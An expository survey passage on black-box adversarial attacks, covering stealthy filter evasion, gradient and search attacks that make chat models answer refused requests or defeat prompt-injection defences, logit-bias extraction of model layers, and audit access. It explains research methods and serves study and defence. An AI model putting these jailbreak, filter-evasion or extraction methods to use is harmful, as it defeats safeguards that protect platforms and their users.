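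Attackers can avoid this expense by using public models. The ten or so that Juuti and colleagues used fit on one graphics card with 6 GB of memory. In laboratory tests on networks trained on the same ImageNet classes, the median successful PRISM attack took between 8 and 14 queries. Against Google's service, which had different training data and labels, PRISM took hundreds of queries.

### Queries that raise an alarm

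A filter for malware or banned images does not treat all queries alike. If someone uploads a harmless picture, nothing happens, but if the filter recognises a banned one, the platform may suspend the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore proposed measuring an attack by

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

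Here $c_0$ is the cost of any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a query that the filter flags as bad.

Label-only attacks make many queries that get flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues tested them on a ResNet-50, treating each image's original class as banned content. HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to reduce the perturbation to a Euclidean norm of 10, and the classifier flagged 953 of them. If each flag led to an account ban, the attacker would lose 953 accounts on one image. The classifier flagged 74% of RayS's queries and 84% of the Boundary Attack's.

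These attacks work at the decision boundary, where about half of all small moves lead back to the original class, which the filter flags. An attacker who tests random directions can't avoid those flags, because predicting which moves will trigger them would require already knowing the boundary. But an attacker who measures the distance to the boundary along a single line can choose a search that triggers fewer flags. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which someone can drop an egg without breaking it, using as few eggs as possible.

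Suppose the attacker divides the line from an image with the wrong label to the original into 10,000 steps. Binary search finds the boundary in about 14 queries, and the filter flags about seven of them. Moving one step at a time from the wrong-label end takes up to 10,000 queries but raises only one flag, at the end. As a compromise, the attacker can move 100 steps at a time until the first flag, go back 100 steps, and continue in single steps. That takes at most 200 queries and raises two flags. By the cost formula, the compromise costs less than binary search once a flag costs more than about 37 ordinary queries. The single-step search costs less than the compromise only if a flag costs more than 9,800 ordinary queries.

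Counting flags also reverses the ranking of OPT and its successor, Sign-OPT. Each of Sign-OPT's single-query tests gives one bit of information and raises a flag half the time, so Sign-OPT gains two bits per flag. OPT measures the whole distance to the decision boundary and, with the single-step walk, gains about 13 bits per flag.

Debenedetti and colleagues derive bounds in which OPT's gradient estimates need d² times fewer flags than Sign-OPT's, where d is the number of input coordinates. That factor is a poor guide to actual attacks, because the derivation uses T/d directions per step in an attack of T steps, which is less than one when the attack takes fewer steps than the image has coordinates. In their experiments, redesigned attacks raised 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags than the originals.

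RayS cut flags the most for the smallest increase in queries. Its stealthy version brought the median change down to 8/255 with 103 to 181 flags, less than half as many as the original, and took 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total. The stealthiest version of HopSkipJump cut flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this is worthwhile only if a flag costs the attacker about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query. At Clarifai's price, that is $2.40 per flag, which is plausible if a flag means losing an account.

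Later work has criticised these stealthy attacks. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that they can send millions of ordinary queries for every hundred flagged ones, and argues for attacks that take both kinds of query into account. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of adult images. They used 200 photographs, whereas earlier label-only attacks on commercial systems had used three to five. To avoid collecting explicit material, they chose ImageNet photographs that another classifier confidently labelled NSFW. The detector accepts only 8-bit files, so RayS could not measure changes finer than 1/255, and the changes it found were larger than in the laboratory. The median change fell to 32/255 after 172 flags with the original RayS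 and 79 with the stealthy version. Changes of that size are noticeable, but people can still see what the picture shows.

The company behind that detector charges the same for every query, because it expects customers to send adult images. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore avoid the flags by posing as a customer of such a provider, preparing an image there, and using it against any website that runs the same model. The website receives only one upload, so flagging protects a platform best if outsiders can't query its model anywhere else.

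### Comparing attackers with the same resources

Published comparisons of query counts often involve attackers with different resources. Suya and colleagues give the example of ODS-RGF, which uses the gradients of substitute models to choose its search directions. Its designers gave it four substitutes and compared it with Square Attack, which had none. ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 queries and Square Attack 2,317. Suya and colleagues then used the same four models to help Square Attack. They first tried adversarial examples made on the substitutes, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which these failed. The average fell to 117 queries and the attack succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF failed on 2.3% of them.

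Juuti and colleagues found a similar benefit when the target returns only its top class and score. On ResNet-152, NES averaged 34,689 queries. Trying one transferred image first lowered the average to 14,754, and trying two versions of PRISM before NES lowered it to 1,419. On Inception v3, which resembled the substitutes less, the full sequence still averaged 13,477 queries. An attacker who can switch methods needs a long search only when the shorter attempts fail, so the query count for the best single method overstates how many queries an attack takes.

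Suya and colleagues similarly complain that researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of gradient steps, when an attacker cares about the time they take. In their tests, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of steps, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when both ran for the same time. Running MIDI-FGSM for longer raised its success rate in targeted attacks from under 20% to nearly 80%. The examples fooled the substitute models almost at once, long before the success rate on the target levelled off, so an attacker has no good way of knowing when to stop.

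Easy tests hide such differences, because success rates can't rank attacks when nearly all of them succeed on nearly every image. Halving the pixel limit to 8/255 lowered the success rates of some of the transfer attacks to below 60%. In their survey, Suya and colleagues also found little work on the attacker they consider most realistic, who has many roughly similar images but none from the target's distribution.

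### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Criminals may have cheaper options than any of these attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of incidents involving AI, and found no cases that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing samples from July 2022 that its deep-learning detector could not classify with confidence. They report that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been known for decades.

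They also cite Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. The filter also does not respond instantly, so an attacker can't easily tell which layer blocked a message or why. An attack that assumes each query gets an answer from a single model would get little useful information.

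Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, and both relied only on their expertise. The third-place team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so the lower query count may have taken more working time. None of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 counted human effort, and only three gave a cost in dollars.

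This evidence could miss a successful gradient attack. An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported, and an adversarial image that gets through a filter looks like an ordinary error. The phishing samples were pages the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled it completely would have been left out. Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients and conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

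Their argument is strongest where outsiders can't query the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. An outside attacker has neither the gradients nor a way to send test queries, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so changing one may produce impossible traffic. The paper argues that the most practical attack is to make blind changes, which need neither a model nor queries, and that most defences against gradient attacks are not worth the resources they require.

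*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes up the same objection for a detector in actual use. Its attack uses the gradient to shortlist promising changes, then tests them. The paper suggests that an attacker who does not compute gradients would run much the same search but pick candidates at random. If so, the gradient mainly reduces the number of trials. Testing more candidates per step helped the gradient attack only up to a point, because the shortlist already contained the changes that mattered.

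Whether a defence should still be tested against gradient-based attacks depends on what its developers claim it does. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence must withstand even attacks that nobody has developed yet. But a company also has to divide up its security budget, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Both positions can be right, as long as the company does not claim that a defence that only raises an attacker's costs makes its model resistant to adversarial examples.

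Expense does not seem to be what keeps attackers from using these methods, since fooling Clarifai's filter cost about 48 cents per image. Old tricks cost even less and still work. If a platform blocked them, query-based attacks could become the next cheapest option.

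## Language models and text inputs (2023 to 2026)

Finite differences require small changes to the input, which text does not allow. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for LLaMA, a family of models with public weights, and about 100,000 for GPT-4. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't move a token 1% of the way towards another, so there is no interval h to shrink. The paper lists this first among the reasons why earlier methods of copying a network, some of which used finite differences, do not work on commercial language models.

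The loss carries over more easily. For a text classifier it can still be cross-entropy. For a model that writes text, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model answers the input x with a chosen text $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

### The gradient over tokens

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and everything after that step is continuous. Backpropagation therefore gives a gradient g of the loss with respect to the embedding of any token in the input. If $E_a$ is the embedding of the current token and $E_b$ that of a possible replacement, the first-order formula predicts the effect of the swap:

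$$L(b) - L(a) \approx g \cdot (E_b - E_a).$$

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack based on this estimate. The attack scores every possible swap at every position with one forward and one backward pass, whereas an attacker without gradients has to run the model once for each swap.

The prediction is only rough, as an example with a vocabulary of three tokens shows. Suppose a classifier reads one-word reviews and the embeddings are (1, 0) for "good", (0.5, 0) for "fine" and (0.8, 2) for "solid". The logit for "positive" is $2e_1 - e_2^2$ for an embedding $(e_1, e_2)$. For the review "good", the logit is 2, the probability of "positive" is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is (−0.238, 0).

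| Replacement for "good" | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss | New probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 0.119 | 0.186 | 0.73 |
| "solid" | 0.048 | 2.360 | 0.08 |

The gradient ranks "fine" above "solid", although only "solid" changes the label. At "good" the loss is flat in the second number, so the formula misses the effect of the squared term. An attacker changing pixels could take a short step and compute a new gradient before the curvature mattered much, but "solid" is a distance of 2 away with no words in between. Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then run the model on each one to measure the real loss.

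Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, mostly by replacing single characters in the stories. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one story changed the classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. Their attack succeeded on more than 90% of stories even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic, and it did better than an attack that tried random characters. Training the classifier on gradient-based examples lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on randomly changed stories lowered the rate only to 95.6%.

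Whole words were harder to attack, because text has no good equivalent of a limit on the size of a perturbation. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes one word but also changes the correct answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements likely to preserve the meaning, one or two swaps produced adversarial examples for just 2% of the film reviews that their word-level classifier had labelled correctly.

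### Searching with and without gradients

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used gradient shortlists to try to make chat models answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. By a later count, the attack takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each to optimise a passage of only 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, trying every possible swap of one token would take about 640,000 runs of the model per step. The gradient reduces this work by a factor of 1,250, but the whole attack still takes 256,000 runs.

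Zou and colleagues also tested how well different optimisers could make an open model produce an exact string. Theirs succeeded in 88% of cases. An earlier method that considered swaps at only one position per step succeeded in 25%, and two methods that treated the tokens as continuous values never succeeded. Their passages also transferred to commercial models of the time, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. They suggest that the OpenAI models were easier targets because one of the source models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. This would fit the link between similarity and transfer in image classifiers.

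An attacker who sees token probabilities but not gradients can still compute the loss of any candidate, but has no gradient to shortlist which candidates to try. An attacker who sees only text is in much the same position as a label-only attacker, because the answer either is what the attacker wanted or isn't. In text attacks, unlike image attacks, another language model can substitute for the gradient by reading the failed attempts and proposing better ones.

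*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

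| Attack | What it used from the target | Defences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient shortlist | Parameters | 1 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | Output text and, for most scores, token probabilities | 4 | 98% on the defence that the gradient attack also faced; from over 80% to 100% on the others |
| Search by a language model | Output text, plus the detector's score where there was one | 8 | 47% to 100%, depending on the defence and the model behind it |

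In the search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and a second graded the results from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues explain that recording only success or failure would have turned the attack into a random search. Like survival under noise in the work of Ilyas and colleagues, the grade turns a yes-or-no answer into a score that the attacker can improve gradually.

The reinforcement-learning attack uses gradients, but only those of the attacker's own model. That model writes candidate texts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each text is discrete, but the average score changes smoothly with the parameters of the attacker's model. NES relies on the same smoothness when it moves a distribution of images instead of a single image.

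Nasr and colleagues ran the gradient attack on one defence, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that gradients are worthless against text. But they call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. This is a large change from image classifiers, where a few dozen gradient steps are usually enough for an attack to succeed.

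The reported success rate of more than 90% against most defences also depends on the model being defended. Against Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust, the search succeeded 99% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro but 47% with GPT-5 Mini. Even with no defence, it succeeded only 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini. The median number of queries was between 13 and 110, but these medians include only the cases solved within 800 queries.

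People did better than the search. More than 500 entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios attempted by both the contestants and the search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran once. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate ideas, so the same method with a newer model would probably be stronger.

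### Why providers restrict token probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Some services return the logarithms of the largest probabilities, usually called logprobs. Customers use logprobs to judge how confident a model is, but they also give score-based attackers the scores they need, and they can reveal parts of the model.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of h numbers by a fixed matrix to get one logit per token, where h is the model's width, not a difference interval. If the vocabulary had three tokens and h were 2, every list of logits would lie on a single plane, and any third list would be a combination of two independent ones. Real models have far more tokens than h, so an attacker can collect lists of logits for many inputs and count how many are independent to estimate h. On an open model with a width of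 2,048, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found 2,047 independent lists. The same lists also reveal the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

No commercial service that they knew of returned all the logits, but several let customers add a number, the logit bias, to the logit of any chosen token. This made it possible to measure tokens outside the visible list. Suppose that the service shows only the top token and its probability. Lowering the logit of another token t by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase gives the probability of t:

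$$p_t = \frac{1 - p_{\text{top}}/p'_{\text{top}}}{1 - 1/e}.$$

(The paper calls this quantity the logprob, but the formula gives the probability.) If the top token's probability rises from 0.600 to 0.640, t has a probability of about 0.10. The attacker has in effect taken a finite difference on the output side, where the service allows an interval of any size, instead of over the input tokens, which can't be changed in small steps.

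For less than $20, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the logprobs alone would not have stopped it, because an attacker who can set the logit bias can use binary search to find how much bias makes a given token the answer, just as a label-only attacker searches for a decision boundary. The best version of the attack without logprobs needed 3.7 queries per logit.

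*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same weakness but concludes that providers don't need to change their practice. Customers can use the leak to notice when a provider has changed a model, which makes the provider more accountable.

Logprobs can also reveal things about the input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three open models yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers on the logits of the one-word answers. The logits for "yes" and "no" revealed little except properties that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. Classifiers given more of the top logits could also identify the sphere's size and material, which were not part of the question. Fedzechkina and colleagues say that many services for leading models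 return the top 20. They simulated that limit on the open models and did not test a commercial service.

OpenAI restricted logprobs further for its GPT-5 series. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer quotes an error message, which includes no reason, that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models". Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that two of these models did return logprobs with reasoning switched off. An attacker would find a reasoning model's logprobs hard to use anyway, because the answer depends on the reasoning the model writes first. That reasoning can vary between runs, which adds noise when comparing two queries.

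### Images bring the small interval back

Many language models also accept images. An encoder turns the image into embeddings, which the model processes together with the text embeddings. A pixel's value can change in steps of 1/255 of its range, so an attacker can again use small intervals, random directions and projected steps. An attacker who has the model's parameters can also backpropagate from the output text to the pixels.

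In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) estimated gradients from random directions on images given to three open models. They needed 50,000 iterations to get results comparable to those of a white-box attack with 5,000. This factor of ten is far smaller than the number of pixels in an image, as it was for attacks on classifiers.

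Such estimates need a loss that changes when the image changes slightly, and the probability of a chosen text is the obvious choice. If the service returns only text, as in the attack on DeepSeek-OCR, the measured slope is often zero. The attacker can then rely on transfer instead. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) improves an attack that matches crops of one image to parts of another, and reports higher success rates on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The earlier version had noisy gradients. Two crops that shared most of their pixels had nearly perpendicular gradients, because vision transformers are sensitive to shifts of a few pixels. Much of the improvement comes from reducing that noise, so even an attacker with exact gradients may have to treat them as rough estimates.

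### Who gets to see inside

Anyone can compute the gradients of a model whose weights are free to download. Restricting logprobs doesn't protect such a model, and its developer can't withdraw access later. For models that companies keep private, the question is whether outside testers should get more access than ordinary customers.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Queries can show that a failure exists but can't show that none does, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. They also object that some black-box attacks use many queries to estimate gradients that white-box access would provide "trivially". Testers with the weights could also fine-tune the model to look for dangerous abilities that its safety training had only hidden, or examine its internal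 activations.

One of their examples is flattery, where a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. With queries, a tester can only collect examples and look for a pattern. If a classifier trained on the model's activations could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not treat them differently. Activations are also continuous, so a tester can attack them directly with gradients and avoid the problem of discrete tokens.

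The efficiency argument is strongest for images. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and later results from Nasr and colleagues support this. A tester who only wants inputs that make a chat model misbehave may therefore gain less from gradients than the image literature suggests. The arguments for fine-tuning and examining activations don't depend on which attack is faster.

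Companies have reason to refuse testers white-box access, because a leak could expose trade secrets or let people misuse a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues answer that testers don't need a copy of the weights. They could run their analyses through a special interface or work at the company's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could also bind testers, as they already bind financial auditors who handle confidential data.

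The special interface is the weakest of these answers. Casper and colleagues themselves warn that some internal quantities would let a tester reconstruct parameters, and they say that designing a secure and flexible interface is an open problem. Two months later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that an ordinary commercial interface had exposed an entire layer of a model. On-site work avoids much of this risk but costs more and depends on the company's cooperation.

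*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the system behaves in practice, work for any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs deeper access. Its position is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, and the disagreement is over how often black-box access is enough.

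According to Casper and colleagues, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models as of January 2024 had been black-box. The contestants Nasr and colleagues recruited in 2025 saw somewhat more than a customer would, since they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use. But the organisers did not tell them the models' names or which defences were in place.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies access to a model's written reasoning as black-box, access to log-probabilities and activations as grey-box, and access to gradients as white-box. It says that written reasoning can help testers distinguish a refusal from a real lack of ability. It also says that when testers get only the public version of a model, safety filters can hide what the model can do, and query limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics.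 A company could remove both obstacles without revealing any parameters.
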